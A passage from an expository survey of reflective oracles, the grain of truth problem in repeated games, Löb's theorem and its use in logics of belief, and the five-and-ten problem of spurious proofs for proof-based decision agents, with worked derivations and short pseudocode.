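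The condition is very hard to meet. The other players' strategies are also best replies to their beliefs, so the set of strategies that everyone considers possible must contain the best replies to beliefs over that set. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The example starts with all strategies of the form "cooperate until round *t* or until the other player defects, then defect forever", including the one that never defects first. Whatever probabilities a player gives to these strategies, one of them is her best reply. Adding Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, can put the best reply outside the set.

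Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* why adding the missing strategy can lead to an endless series of additions. If Ann's best strategy is missing from Bob's beliefs, Bob can add it, but his new beliefs may give him a new best strategy that is missing from Ann's beliefs. If she adds that one, her own best strategy may change again. Using a much larger set of strategies doesn't solve the problem by itself. A best reply to beliefs about all computable strategies generally isn't computable, so it falls outside that set. The set of all strategies, computable or not, is too large for useful probabilities.

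Leike and colleagues found a set that works. It consists of all the strategies that programs can carry out with the help of one fixed reflective oracle, including every computable strategy. A program with the oracle can form a weighted mixture of all the strategies in the set, because the oracle fills in the missing probabilities of programs that never stop. The program can then play a best reply to that mixture by asking the oracle which act is worth more, much as in the $20 example, so the best reply is also in the set.

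In their 2016 paper, they concentrated on players who don't know the rules of the game, and claimed that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem for known games followed immediately. According to Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2016 paper, that claim was not fully correct and had not been proved. They prove that if all players are Bayesian and share a reflective oracle, play in a known repeated game comes close to that of a near-equilibrium, in which nobody could gain more than a small amount by changing strategy. In Matching Pennies with players who care almost only about the current round, each side ends up choosing heads about half the time. This is surprising because a Bayesian player always has a deterministic best reply, so it never needs to randomise. But programs with the oracle may not be able to carry out that reply.

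### How the solution avoids the impossibility theorems

Between 1997 and 2005 several theorems seemed to show that nothing like this was possible. John Nachbar proved that in many games no set of strategies can have four attractive properties together. One of them, purity, requires that for every random strategy in the set there is also a deterministic one that only makes moves that the random one makes with at least some fixed probability. The set built from a reflective oracle lacks this property because it contains a version of the contrary program. In round *t*, this version asks the oracle what the program numbered *t* in a list of all programs would do, and then does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the set has some number *t* in the list, and in round *t* it makes a move that the contrary program never makes in that round.

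Dean Foster and Peyton Young found a different obstacle in 2001. If one changes the payoffs in Matching Pennies by tiny random amounts, a player's two options will almost never be worth exactly the same to her, so she has no reason to randomise, and a predictable player loses. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their players' beliefs cover only countably many possibilities, which rules out arbitrary changes of this kind. The oracle can also choose how to fill in the probabilities of programs that never stop, which lets it shift the players' beliefs enough to make the two options exactly equal. The reply is logically sound, but it makes the players' randomness depend on how the oracle treats programs that never produce anything, and real players seem unlikely to randomise for a similar reason.

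### When the game is unknown

A player who doesn't know the rules may never learn them, even if her beliefs contain a grain of truth. Leike and colleagues illustrate this with Matching Pennies. One player repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the other always plays heads. The second player wins when the coins differ, so she wins only a third of the rounds. She could win them all by repeating tails, tails, heads. But she began with a strong belief that if she ever played tails, she would get a payoff of zero forever after. Winning a third of the time is better than that, so she never experiments and never finds out that she is wrong. The first player may have a similar belief about departing from his own pattern.

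The remedy is Thompson sampling. The player picks one hypothesis about her surroundings at random, according to her current probabilities, and acts for a while as if it were true. Then she updates and picks again. This makes her try things that a strict Bayesian would avoid. If all players follow this rule, the probability that each is playing a nearly best reply tends to 1, even if they didn't know at first that there were other players. The equilibrium they approach can still be a bad one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that two such players might not end up cooperating in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because constant defection is also an equilibrium.

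### Approximating the oracle

No program can calculate the answers of a reflective oracle. If one could, a second program could use it to find the probability that the oracle answers yes to "Does this program output 1 with probability above 1/2?" The second program could then output 0 if that probability is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. It tosses no coins, so the oracle must always answer yes or always answer no, and in either case the program's output contradicts the answer. The earlier program M avoids this contradiction because it receives a random answer instead of calculating the answer's probability.

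But Leike and colleagues proved that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable. This means that a program can produce a series of estimates that converge to the true odds of each of the oracle's answers, though nobody can tell at any given time how close they are. The program lists all questions in order. At stage *k*, it looks for rough odds for the first *k* questions. These odds must agree with what the programs in the questions do within *k* steps and stay close to the odds from the stage before. If there are none, it goes back and changes an earlier choice. Each stage has only finitely many choices, so the program returns to it only finitely often, and the odds eventually settle.

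A reflective oracle therefore can't serve as a halting oracle, even though it answers questions about the output of every program. It can answer at random and can assign an output to a program that never stops, so one can't tell from its answers whether a program halts. The approximation is of theoretical interest only, because the search may take arbitrarily long before a given answer becomes reliable.

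### Agents that predict their own choices

Spohn and Levi denied that a deliberating agent should have probabilities for its own choices. Self-AIXI, an idealised agent that Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, depends on such probabilities. It is a variant of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an agent that considers every computable environment, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and plans the best sequence of future acts. Self-AIXI instead predicts its own later acts, as it would predict anything else, and picks the act that is best now given that prediction.

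The agent's predictions can become accurate only if its actual strategy is among those it considers possible. This is the grain of truth problem for a single player, and Catt and colleagues assumed it was solved. Wyeth and colleagues solve it by showing that a program with a reflective oracle can carry out Self-AIXI's strategy while holding beliefs about all strategies of that type, including its own. They don't show that the agent does as well as one that plans ahead. The known proof of that requires a further condition, roughly that the agent's self-prediction doesn't get much worse after an act it wouldn't normally take. Meulemans and colleagues show that this condition fails for agents that weight hypotheses by simplicity in the usual way, and they avoid the problem by letting the agent plan further ahead as time goes on.

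Meulemans and colleagues also extend self-prediction to agents whose hypotheses describe whole universes that include the agent itself. Such an agent's own choice can be evidence about what similar agents will do, and it uses that evidence as EDT recommends. Suppose two copies of a program play the prisoner's dilemma once. Agents of the 2015 design defect, because defecting causes a better result whatever the copy does. An agent that treats its choice as evidence of the copy's choice cooperates. A reflective oracle can therefore be used with either CDT or EDT, so it doesn't settle the dispute between them.

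The same paper proposes an alternative for such agents, the reflective universal inductor. A reflective oracle answers questions about individual programs, while the inductor predicts the next symbol in any sequence. It uses a weighted mixture of all programs that can consult the inductor. Its predictions depend on what those programs do, which in turn depends on its predictions, so the paper again has to prove that a consistent solution exists.

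The inductor's advantage is that it excludes programs that never stop from the mixture, whereas a reflective oracle may assign them arbitrary predictions. Meulemans and colleagues admit that this matters little if the true environment is computable, because predictions from a reflective oracle then become accurate anyway. Agents that use the inductor must also all start from the same probabilities, while agents with a reflective oracle can start from different beliefs. In addition, a program must fix in advance how many times it will consult the inductor before its next output, so the agents can plan only a limited number of steps ahead. Agents with a reflective oracle can plan without limit.

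### Shared oracles and untaken acts

Every result about several players assumes that they all consult the same reflective oracle. This is a strong assumption, because the choice of oracle already determines which equilibrium they play. If one driver used an oracle that selects left and the other used one that selects right, each would predict the other wrongly and they would crash every time. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to see what could justify the assumption for players in general. They suggest, more speculatively, that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. The assumption is much more natural for an agent that predicts only itself, since it has no one else to agree with.

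An oracle also gives little guidance about acts that an agent is certain not to take. The probability of a result given such an act is undefined, because calculating it would mean dividing by zero, as with the EDT agent that is sure it will stay in Damascus. A program that attempts the calculation may never stop, and the oracle's answer is then only partly constrained. The agents of the 2015 paper avoid this only because their designer gives them a program that specifies what each act would cause. An EDT agent has no such program, so if it is certain to take the $20, an oracle could consistently answer that taking the $15 would bring disaster, and the agent would never have a reason to check. The oracle couldn't consistently answer that taking the $15 would bring a fortune, because the agent would then take it.

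Mixtures over all programs avoid the division by zero because they give every finite series of events a positive probability. But an agent's expectations about what would follow an act it never takes then come from its initial beliefs, not from experience. The Matching Pennies player who always chose heads had a well-defined probability for what would happen if she chose tails, but that probability led her to keep choosing heads and lose two rounds out of three.

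## Löb's theorem: why a consistent system cannot vouch for its own proofs

Curry's sentence, which seemed to prove that Santa Claus exists, works equally well for any other claim. The American logician Haskell Curry published the paradox in 1942. Let F be the claim to prove, and let C be the sentence "If this sentence is true, then F". With T for "is true", Schema T gives

T⌜C⌝ ↔ (T⌜C⌝ → F),

because the right-hand side is C itself. The rest takes four lines:

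1. T⌜C⌝ → (T⌜C⌝ → F). This is the left-to-right half of the equivalence.
2. T⌜C⌝ → F. Line 1 asks for the same condition twice, and meeting it once is enough. Logicians call this step contraction.
3. T⌜C⌝, because line 2 is the right-hand side of the equivalence.
4. F, from lines 2 and 3.

The derivation reaches F without using explosion, so even Graham Priest, who calls the liar sentence both true and false, admits in a 2021 essay for Inference that he can't accept the derivation. The usual diagnosis, due to Tarski, is that no language of this kind can have Schema T for all its own sentences.

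### From "true" to "provable"

PA does have a provability predicate, so it contains a version of "If this sentence is provable, then F", which leads to a theorem instead of a paradox.

The theorem came out of a question that the logician Leon Henkin asked in 1952. Gödel's sentence G is equivalent to its own unprovability, and PA can't prove it if PA is consistent. Henkin asked about a sentence H that is equivalent to its own provability, so that PA proves H ↔ □H. Does PA prove H? Georg Kreisel answered in 1953 that it depends on how one writes the provability predicate, and constructed predicates that give different answers. As *On a Theorem by Bezboruah & Shepherdson* (2026) recounts, Martin Löb then found natural conditions on the predicate under which H is provable. His 1955 paper proved something more general:

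If PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.

This answers Henkin's question, because H ↔ □H includes □H → H, so PA proves H.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, PA proves □φ → φ only when it already proves φ. This is surprising because one would expect PA to prove □φ → φ for every φ, since everything PA proves is true.

### The conditions and the proof

Löb's three conditions hold for all sentences φ and ψ:

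1. If PA proves φ, then PA proves □φ. Anyone who has a proof can check it, and PA can carry out the check.
2. PA proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). Given a proof of "if φ, then ψ" and a proof of φ, one can join them to get a proof of ψ.
3. PA proves □φ → □□φ. This is condition 1 again, but now as a statement that PA itself can prove.

Condition 1 applies only to theorems, so it doesn't mean that PA proves φ → □φ for every φ. Having φ → □φ for every φ would amount to saying that every truth is provable.

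Now suppose that PA proves □φ → φ. The proof that PA also proves φ follows Curry's argument, with the conditions doing the work of Schema T:

1. L ↔ (□L → φ). The diagonal lemma supplies this sentence L, which amounts to "If this sentence is provable, then φ".
2. □L → □(□L → φ). By line 1, a proof of L can be extended to a proof of the conditional. This uses conditions 1 and 2.
3. □L → (□□L → □φ). If the conditional in line 2 has a proof, and its first half has one too, then so does its second half. This is condition 2.
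4. □L → □□L, by condition 3.
5. □L → □φ, from lines 3 and 4. If L has a proof, so does φ.
6. □L → φ, from line 5 and the supposition that PA proves □φ → φ. This is the only place where the argument uses the supposition.
7. L, because line 6 is the right-hand side of line 1.
8. □L, by condition 1, since lines 1 to 7 are a proof of L.
9. φ, from lines 6 and 8.

PA can formalize this whole argument, so it also proves □(□φ → φ) → □φ. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this formula first appeared as a principle of modal logic in a 1963 paper by Timothy Smiley on the logical basis of ethics, which didn't discuss arithmetic.

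Self-reference through □ behaves much better than self-reference through "true". In 1975 Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved a theorem about sentences that are built from "not", "if" and □ and refer to themselves only inside a □. PA can prove each such sentence equivalent to one without self-reference, and any two sentences with the same self-referential definition are provably equivalent. Gödel's G, for example, is equivalent to the claim that PA is consistent, and L is equivalent to □φ → φ. Henkin's sentence has to be a theorem, unlike the truth-teller, which can consistently be taken as either true or false.

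### Gödel's second incompleteness theorem

Let φ be the contradiction 0 = 1. Then □φ → φ means "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1". Since PA proves that 0 is not 1, this is equivalent to "0 = 1 is not provable", which means that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if PA proves this, it also proves 0 = 1. So if PA is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

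Conversely, one can derive Löb's theorem from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and some people find this argument easier to believe. Suppose PA proves □φ → φ, and add not-φ to PA as an axiom. The new theory proves that φ has no proof in PA. But if PA can't prove φ, then adding not-φ causes no contradiction, so the new theory has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it must be inconsistent. Not-φ therefore contradicts PA, so PA proves φ.

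### What the theorem rules out

By Löb's theorem, PA proves □φ → φ exactly when it proves φ. If φ is 2 + 2 = 4, PA proves the instance, because it proves φ anyway. If φ is 1 + 1 = 3, the instance amounts to "PA does not prove that 1 + 1 = 3". If PA is consistent, this is true, but PA can't prove it. PA also can't prove some instances where φ is true. The strengthened finite Ramsey theorem, a result about colourings of finite sets, is true but unprovable in PA, so PA can't prove "if PA proves this theorem, then the theorem is true".

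Löb's theorem gives no reason to doubt that PA is sound, and a stronger theory such as standard set theory can prove that it is. But the stronger theory can't prove its own soundness, and a program that has to approve a successor as powerful as itself faces this difficulty. Even if PA could prove its own consistency, the proof wouldn't be very reassuring, since an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including the claim that it is consistent.

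The theorem requires a *proof* of □φ → φ, because line 8 applies condition 1 to everything before it. It doesn't state that PA proves (□φ → φ) → φ. If φ is 1 + 1 = 3 and PA is consistent, then □φ → φ is true and φ is false, so this longer conditional is false.

### Changing the predicate or the logic

Kreisel's answer to Henkin suggests a way out by choosing a different provability predicate. Barkley Rosser devised one in 1936. If all possible proofs are listed in a fixed order, φ is Rosser-provable when a proof of φ appears before any proof of not-φ. If a theory is consistent, exactly the same sentences are provable and Rosser-provable, as *An Introduction to Mathematical Logic* (2023) notes. Yet PA can prove that 0 = 1 is not Rosser-provable, because a proof of 0 ≠ 1 appears in the list and PA can check that none of the finitely many earlier entries is a proof of 0 = 1.

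So PA proves its own consistency in Rosser's sense. But *Visibility Theory* (2026) points out that condition 2 or condition 3 must fail for such a predicate, since Löb's theorem would otherwise follow. Condition 2 might fail because proofs of "if φ, then ψ" and of φ may both come before any refutation, while the proof of ψ that combines them comes later in the list, perhaps after a refutation of ψ. A program that used "Rosser-provable" as its standard might therefore be unable to show that its conclusions can be safely combined. The consistency proof is also less valuable than it looks, because 0 = 1 could fail to be Rosser-provable even if PA were inconsistent. Kreisel later changed his mind and came to think that a sensible provability predicate must provably satisfy conditions like Löb's.

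Priest would rather change the logic. On the standard view, some instances of Schema T are not true, whereas all instances of □φ → φ are true but PA fails to prove some of them. Priest thinks an axiom system meant to capture the truths of arithmetic should prove these as well. The proof of Löb's theorem must then fail, and the only steps he finds open to doubt are contraction and modus ponens, which infers B from A and "if A, then B". Some theories of arithmetic without modus ponens prove every arithmetical truth, including every instance of □φ → φ. They also prove both G and not-G, but they don't prove every sentence, because they don't allow explosion. Whether they prove Henkin's sentence is unknown.

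This is a major loss for a program. It could prove "if the sensor reads red, the valve is open" and "the sensor reads red", and still have no general justification for concluding that the valve is open.

### Smullyan's reasoner

Löb's proof doesn't depend on what □ means, so it works equally well if □ stands for belief, provided the three conditions hold. The logician Raymond Smullyan developed this idea in *Logicians who reason about themselves* (1986), where he treats a person who believes things as the counterpart of a system that proves them. In his book *Forever Undecided*, the reasoners visit an island where every native is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. A type 1 reasoner believes every tautology, and believes ψ whenever he believes both φ and "if φ, then ψ". A type 4 reasoner satisfies the belief versions of all three of Löb's conditions.

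The island makes self-reference possible without any coding. Suppose a native tells a type 4 visitor, "If you ever believe that I am a knight, then there is gold on this island." The visitor knows the rules of the island, so he believes that the native is a knight if and only if this statement is true. That gives him a sentence like L. Suppose he also trusts himself about gold, in that he believes "If I ever believe that there is gold here, then there is." He can then reason as follows:

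1. Suppose I come to believe that he is a knight. Then I will believe what he told me, and I will also believe that I believe he is a knight. So I will believe that there is gold.
2. If I believe that there is gold, there is. So if I ever believe that he is a knight, there is gold.
3. That is exactly what he told me, so he is a knight.
4. Now I believe that he is a knight, so there is gold.

The native may still be a knave, and the island may have no gold. His statement is then false, as a knave's must be, because there is no gold even though the visitor believes the native is a knight. The visitor's mistake was to assume, before he had any evidence of gold, that if he believed there was gold, he would be right. His logic and his knowledge of the island were sound. Smullyan calls a reasoner modest if he believes "If I believe φ, then φ" only when he already believes φ. By Löb's theorem, every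 type 4 reasoner who can form sentences like L is modest. If he is inconsistent, this is trivial, because he believes everything.

However, a reasoner runs into trouble only under certain conditions. In *Forever Undecided*, Smullyan imagines a native who says, "You will never know that I'm a knight", which is a version of the knower paradox. A visitor who replies "That's interesting" and walks away without thinking about it again avoids the paradox.

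### Standard logics of knowledge and belief

The logics that philosophers and computer scientists usually use to describe ideal agents don't make those agents modest. In the preprint *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) argues that these logics become inconsistent once their agents can reason about sentences that refer to themselves.

S4 and S5 are logics of knowledge. In both, the agent knows every theorem, knows the consequences of what it knows, and, when it knows something, knows that it knows it. These are Löb's three conditions, and the third is called positive introspection. S5 also has negative introspection, which means that if the agent doesn't know φ, it knows that it doesn't. Both logics include factivity, under the name "truth axiom". Since the agent knows every theorem, it knows this axiom. By Löb's theorem it then knows every sentence, so by factivity every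 sentence is true.

KD45 is a logic of belief with both kinds of introspection. It replaces the truth axiom with a much weaker one, that the agent never believes a contradiction. But this is already too much:

1. The agent doesn't believe that 0 = 1.
2. So "if the agent believes that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" holds, because its condition is false.
3. Line 2 is a theorem, so the agent believes it.
4. By Löb's theorem, the agent believes that 0 = 1, which contradicts line 1.

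This agent becomes inconsistent merely by believing that it is consistent, by the same argument as Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Thomason's believer became inconsistent by making a stronger assumption, that all its beliefs are true.

Defenders of S4 and S5 can answer that these logics treat knowledge as an operator and so contain no self-referring sentences. Ahrenbach replies that people understand self-referring sentences, so a logic for human-like agents should include them. He adds that game theorists already use self-reference when they define φ as common knowledge if φ is true and everyone knows that φ is common knowledge. This second point is weak because the self-reference in that definition, unlike that in the liar and in L, doesn't come after a "not" or an "if", and adding common knowledge to S5 causes no contradiction. The first point is stronger, and Perlis made much the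 same argument in 1988.

### Two proposed replacements

Ahrenbach proposes two logics that cover both knowledge and belief. In both of them, whatever the agent knows is true, the agent believes whatever it knows, and its beliefs are consistent. It knows every theorem, and both its knowledge and its beliefs are closed under simple inference. Both logics give up positive and negative introspection, for belief as well as knowledge, so Löb's third condition fails and his proof doesn't go through. Each adds one further axiom in their place:

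- Reasonable Belief: if the agent believes φ, it doesn't believe that it fails to know φ.
- Supported Belief: if the agent believes φ, it doesn't *know* that it fails to know φ.

He rejects a stronger axiom, that the agent believes it knows whatever it believes, because this would bring back positive introspection. He also thinks such a belief would be overconfident.

Giving up introspection seems reasonable in a logic of human knowledge, since people are often unsure whether they really know something, but less so for a program. If a program keeps its beliefs in a list, it can look up φ, find it there, and add "φ is on my list", so positive introspection is relatively easy for it.

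The more serious problem is that neither logic is safe from self-reference. The knower paradox doesn't need introspection. The shorter proof from Perlis uses only the truth axiom and the rule that the agent knows every theorem, and both logics keep these for knowledge. A sentence equivalent to "The agent does not know this sentence" therefore still produces a contradiction. The preprint shows only that Löb's theorem doesn't follow from the axioms, not that self-referring sentences can be added consistently.

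Reasonable Belief causes similar trouble for belief. An agent that believes it doesn't believe φ must also believe that it doesn't know φ, since knowing would involve believing. By Reasonable Belief, it then doesn't believe φ, so the agent is right whenever it believes that it doesn't believe something. Halbach and Horsten (2021), in *Self-Referential Gettier Sentences*, credit Jan Heylen with observing that a principle of this form, for justified belief, is already contradictory. Thomason's sentence B, "The agent does not believe B", shows why. If the agent believed B, it would believe that it doesn't believe B, and by the principle it would be right. So it doesn't believe B. This proves B, and because the agent believes every theorem, it must also believe B, which is a contradiction.

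Supported Belief is meant to be a weaker axiom than Reasonable Belief, but given the rest of the logic it implies Reasonable Belief. Suppose an agent believes that it is raining and also believes that it doesn't know this. Then it believes "It is raining and I don't know it". Nobody can know a sentence of that form, because they would have to both know and not know that it is raining. This is a theorem, so the agent knows that it doesn't know the sentence. By Supported Belief, it then doesn't believe the sentence, which is a contradiction. An agent that satisfies Supported Belief therefore never believes φ while believing that it doesn't know φ, as Reasonable Belief requires. The two logics have the same theorems and the same contradictions.

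Halbach and Horsten suggest a repair for the knowledge half. They doubt that an agent knows everything it can prove. A proof may give the agent a justified belief, but they hold that a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge, as with the sentence "I do not know this sentence". This would block the knower paradox, but it would also require rejecting the principle of Reasonable Belief.

A simpler course, following the example of PA, is to keep introspection and give up the agent's belief in its own consistency. Ahrenbach acknowledges that agents for which Löb's theorem holds can be useful, since programs can use it to cooperate. But he objects that without the consistency axiom, a logic of belief no longer tells agents how to reason correctly and merely describes agents that sometimes contradict themselves. This seems to confuse having consistent beliefs with believing that one has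 them. PA's inability to prove its own consistency doesn't make it inconsistent. A designer can also state that a program's beliefs are consistent, and even prove it in a stronger theory, as long as nobody adds that statement to the program's own beliefs.

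## The five-and-ten problem: proofs that make a good option look bad

An agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about how much money it gets, so it should take the $10. But if the agent knows its own code and chooses by proving what each option leads to, it can end up taking the $5, because Löb's theorem lets it validly prove that if it takes the $10, it gets nothing.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, write the world and the agent as two programs. U returns the money the agent gets, and A returns the agent's choice:

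```
U():
    if A() = 10: return 10
    if A() = 5:  return 5

A():
    for a long but limited time, search for proofs of
        "(A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)"
        where x and y are 0, 5 or 10
    if a proof turns up with x > y: return 5
    otherwise: return 10
```

The recursion theorem lets each program refer to the other's code. A is a simple proof-based agent, which means it looks for proofs of the form "if I do *a*, I get utility *u*" and takes the act with the best proved utility. Specifically, A looks for a proof that the $5 is better, and takes the $10 if it doesn't find one. If A searches for long enough, it always finds such a proof and takes the $5, even though U's code clearly makes each bill worth its face value.

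### The derivation

If the agent does not take the $10, then "If I take ten, I get nothing" and "If I take ten, I get a million dollars" are both true in logic, because their condition is false. In ordinary English both would be false, because they would describe what the agent would get if it took the $10. In logic, each statement rules out only the case where the agent takes the $10 and gets an amount other than the one stated.

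This would be harmless if the agent could prove such sentences only after choosing, but Löb's theorem lets it prove one beforehand. Let P be the sentence "Taking five yields 5, and taking ten yields 0", or in symbols (A = 5 → U = 5) and (A = 10 → U = 0).

1. Suppose P has a proof that the agent has time to find.
2. Then the agent finds a proof with x > y, so it takes five.
3. U therefore returns 5, which makes the first half of P true.
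4. The agent does not take ten, which makes the second half of P true as well.
5. So if P is provable, P is true. This argument used only the code of A and U, so PA can carry it out, and PA proves □P → P.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
7. The agent finds a proof of P and takes five.

Because the search is limited, □P must mean here that P has a proof within the agent's limit. Step 6 then needs a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which applies only if the limit is high enough. An agent with a very low limit would find no proof and take the $10.

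Demski and Garrabrant call the proof of P a spurious proof. P is true, but only because the agent acts on the proof. The agent can't correct its choice by thinking longer, because the proof contains no mistake, or by learning from experience, because it never takes the $10.

*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem*, a forum post, illustrates this with a starker choice between drinking coffee, worth 1, and dying, worth −100. Someone adopts the rule "If I can prove that I will choose death, I'll choose it; otherwise I'll have coffee." A proof that he will choose death would make him choose it, so by Löb's theorem there is such a proof, and he dies. Nobody would adopt this rule on purpose, but agent A follows an equivalent one, because a proof that it will take five also yields a proof that ten is worth nothing.

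### Which proof the agent finds first

In Demski and Garrabrant's program, a proof can only lead the agent to take five, and taking ten is the default. They admit this is slightly unfair. A fairer agent would search for any proof about what the two bills yield, stop at the first one it finds, and take the bill that proof supports. Step 2 then no longer follows, because even if P has a proof, the agent may first find the ordinary proof that ten yields 10.

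Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, marks the steps that depend on this, which go from "there is a proof" to "the agent will find this proof". For example, the agent has to know that if "ten yields 0" has a proof, it will find that proof before any proof that ten yields something else. These steps can't be valid for every search order, because the agent could then use the same argument to prove that it takes ten, and PA would be inconsistent.

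Looking at short proofs first works with the two bills, because the ordinary proof can be read straight off U's code. It can fail in a more complicated world, where the ordinary proof has to cover the complicated part but a spurious proof can skip it. Suppose U runs a very long computation before it pays out the $10. The ordinary proof that taking ten yields 10 has to go through that computation. The spurious proof only has to show that the agent won't take ten, so it stays about as short as before.

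### A searcher that supplies only valid proofs

That last example comes from *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, by Vladimir Slepnev, writing as cousin_it (2012). Slepnev developed much of the early theory of proof-based agents on the forum LessWrong. His main example in that piece is an agent that receives its proofs from a separate program, Q.

The agent can do act 1, which yields 5, or something else, which yields 10. It checks any proof Q supplies. If the proof is valid and shows that some act *a* yields *u* and that not doing *a* yields at most *u*, the agent does *a*. Otherwise it decides in its own way. This seems safe because the agent relies on Q only to find proofs and checks each one itself.

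Let X be the sentence "If the agent does act 1, it gets 5, and if it doesn't, it gets at most 5." Q searches through all proofs and returns only a proof of X, if it finds one. If X has a proof, Q finds it, the agent accepts it and does act 1, and both halves of X are true. So a proof of X would make X true, and by Löb's theorem X has a proof. Q finds it, and the agent gets 5 instead of 10.

X has to describe the agent as it runs on Q's output. In a first attempt, cousin_it gave the agent a fixed proof that quoted itself in full, which is impossible because a proof can't contain its entire text plus anything else. X avoids this problem by mentioning the short program Q instead of the proof.

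In a comment on the post, Vladimir Nesov points out that Q differs from an ordinary searcher only in that it disregards the ordinary proofs. He compares this to motivated skepticism, the habit of demanding more evidence for conclusions one dislikes. Checking that each proof is valid therefore isn't enough to protect the agent, because someone who controls which valid proofs it sees can control what it does.

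A searcher can also behave like Q by accident. It might start with the acts likely to have the shortest proofs, which seems a sensible way to save time. If the other acts involve long computations, it may then reach a spurious proof first. If the long computation turns out to yield 0 instead of 10, act 1 is the better act. The searcher then chooses correctly because of a spurious proof, so its success is not evidence that it reasons well.

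### Whether the agent must prove its own consistency

Some people object that the derivation can't work, because inferring "P" from "P is provable" requires the agent to trust its own proofs. An agent that trusted all its proofs could prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem no consistent agent of this kind can do that.

The derivation uses only □P → P, which is provable in PA from the agent's code. The objection would be right if the derivation used □φ → φ for every sentence φ. A proof of P makes P true because the agent acts on it, so the derivation doesn't need to assume that PA's proofs are reliable in general. Similarly, a program that halts if it finds a proof that it will halt makes the proof's conclusion true by halting. In Demski and Garrabrant's version, the derivation would still work if PA were inconsistent, because the agent takes five as soon as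 it finds any proof that five is better.

The objection does have some force for the even-handed agent. There, one has to show that the spurious proof comes first. A commenter on cousin_it's post tried to do this by arguing that a rival proof would contradict something, but cousin_it replied that the agent can't assume its proof system is sound, since this would imply that the system is consistent. So the derivation needs specific knowledge about the search order. The discussion left open whether a malicious world could trick an agent that simply goes through all proofs by length.

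### Acts with probability zero

An EDT agent that is certain it will take the $5 has a related problem. It can't calculate what taking the $10 would bring, because conditioning on an action with probability zero means dividing by zero. The proof-based agent, by contrast, can prove anything about what taking the $10 would bring.

Making the agent slightly uncertain about its choice isn't enough to solve the problem, as Soares and Fallenstein (2014) show in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. Suppose an agent almost always takes the $5 bill, and would take the $10 bill only if a cosmic ray disturbed its hardware. Conditional on taking the $10, it should expect to be damaged, and might pay a lot to have itself reset. If a reset costs $8, the $10 seems worth only $2, so the agent prefers the $5. Every probability is now well defined, but the agent has calculated what would be true if it malfunctioned,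 which isn't what it needs to know.

Adding randomness raises another difficulty when the world contains copies of the agent. In Newcomb's problem, suppose that the agent and the predictor's model of it each have a small, independent chance of acting at random. If the agent takes one box by chance, that is no evidence that the model did too, so the agent learns nothing about how the prediction depends on its program. If both use the same source of randomness, the agent's random choice is evidence of the model's choice, but cousin_it objects that the designer has then in effect told the agent where its copies are.

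### The chicken rule

Nesov also proposed the best-known remedy for spurious proofs. Before the agent looks for proofs about utilities, it checks for each act whether the theory proves that the agent won't take that act. If it does, the agent takes the act immediately. People call this the chicken rule, or "playing chicken with the universe", after the game in which two drivers head for each other to see who will swerve.

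Suppose that PA is sound, and that an oracle tells the agent which sentences PA can prove. The rule then blocks the spurious proof in the following way:

1. Suppose PA proved "I will not take ten". The agent would take an act that PA had proved it wouldn't take, so PA would have proved a falsehood.
2. Since PA is sound, it has no proof that the agent won't take ten. The same holds for five.
3. PA does prove "If I take ten, I get 10", directly from U's code.
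4. If PA also proved "If I take ten, I get 0", it could combine the two sentences, since the agent can't get both amounts. It would follow that the agent doesn't take ten.
5. By step 2, PA has no proof of that, so it has no proof of "If I take ten, I get 0".
6. The only utilities PA can prove are therefore the correct ones, 5 for five and 10 for ten, and the agent takes ten.

The Löbian derivation now fails because a proof of P no longer makes P true. Suppose the agent checks ten first. If PA proved P, it would also prove that the agent doesn't take ten. The agent would then take ten and get 10, which makes P false.

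If the theory is sound, the agent never has to carry out its threat. But if its designer has included a false axiom implying that the agent will never drive off a cliff, the chicken rule makes the agent drive off the cliff. The rule also seems wrong in principle to many people. Benson-Tilsen objects that the agent is sabotaging its own self-knowledge, and he is not sure that an agent able to edit its own code would keep the rule. He also notes that the rule is hard to adapt to probabilities. The closest equivalent is to take any act with probability zero, but under the 2013 probability logic, which gives the agent almost exact self-knowledge, this may only raise the act's probability to an infinitesimal. The chicken rule also fails on Troll Bridge, where a troll punishes the agent if it crosses in a way that would show its logic to be faulty.

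### Searching from the best outcome down

A well-chosen search order can give the agent the same protection. Benson-Tilsen considers agents that have a fixed list of possible utilities for each act. The agent goes through the list in order, asking an oracle whether PA proves that the act yields each utility, and records the first one for which the answer is yes. It then takes the act with the highest recorded utility.

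He proves that such an agent always writes down either the true utility or the first one on the list. If it writes down a wrong utility, PA proves that the act yields two different amounts, and therefore that the agent won't take it. PA then proves every utility for that act, including the first on the list.

The agent's choice between the two bills therefore depends on where the lists start. Suppose the list for five starts with 5, and the list for ten starts with 0. If PA proved that the agent doesn't take ten, the agent would write down 0 for ten and 5 for five, and take five. By Löb's theorem, PA does prove that it doesn't take ten, so it gets $5. If both lists start with 0 and the agent breaks ties in favour of ten, Benson-Tilsen's theorem implies that it gets $10, with the same bills and the same axioms.

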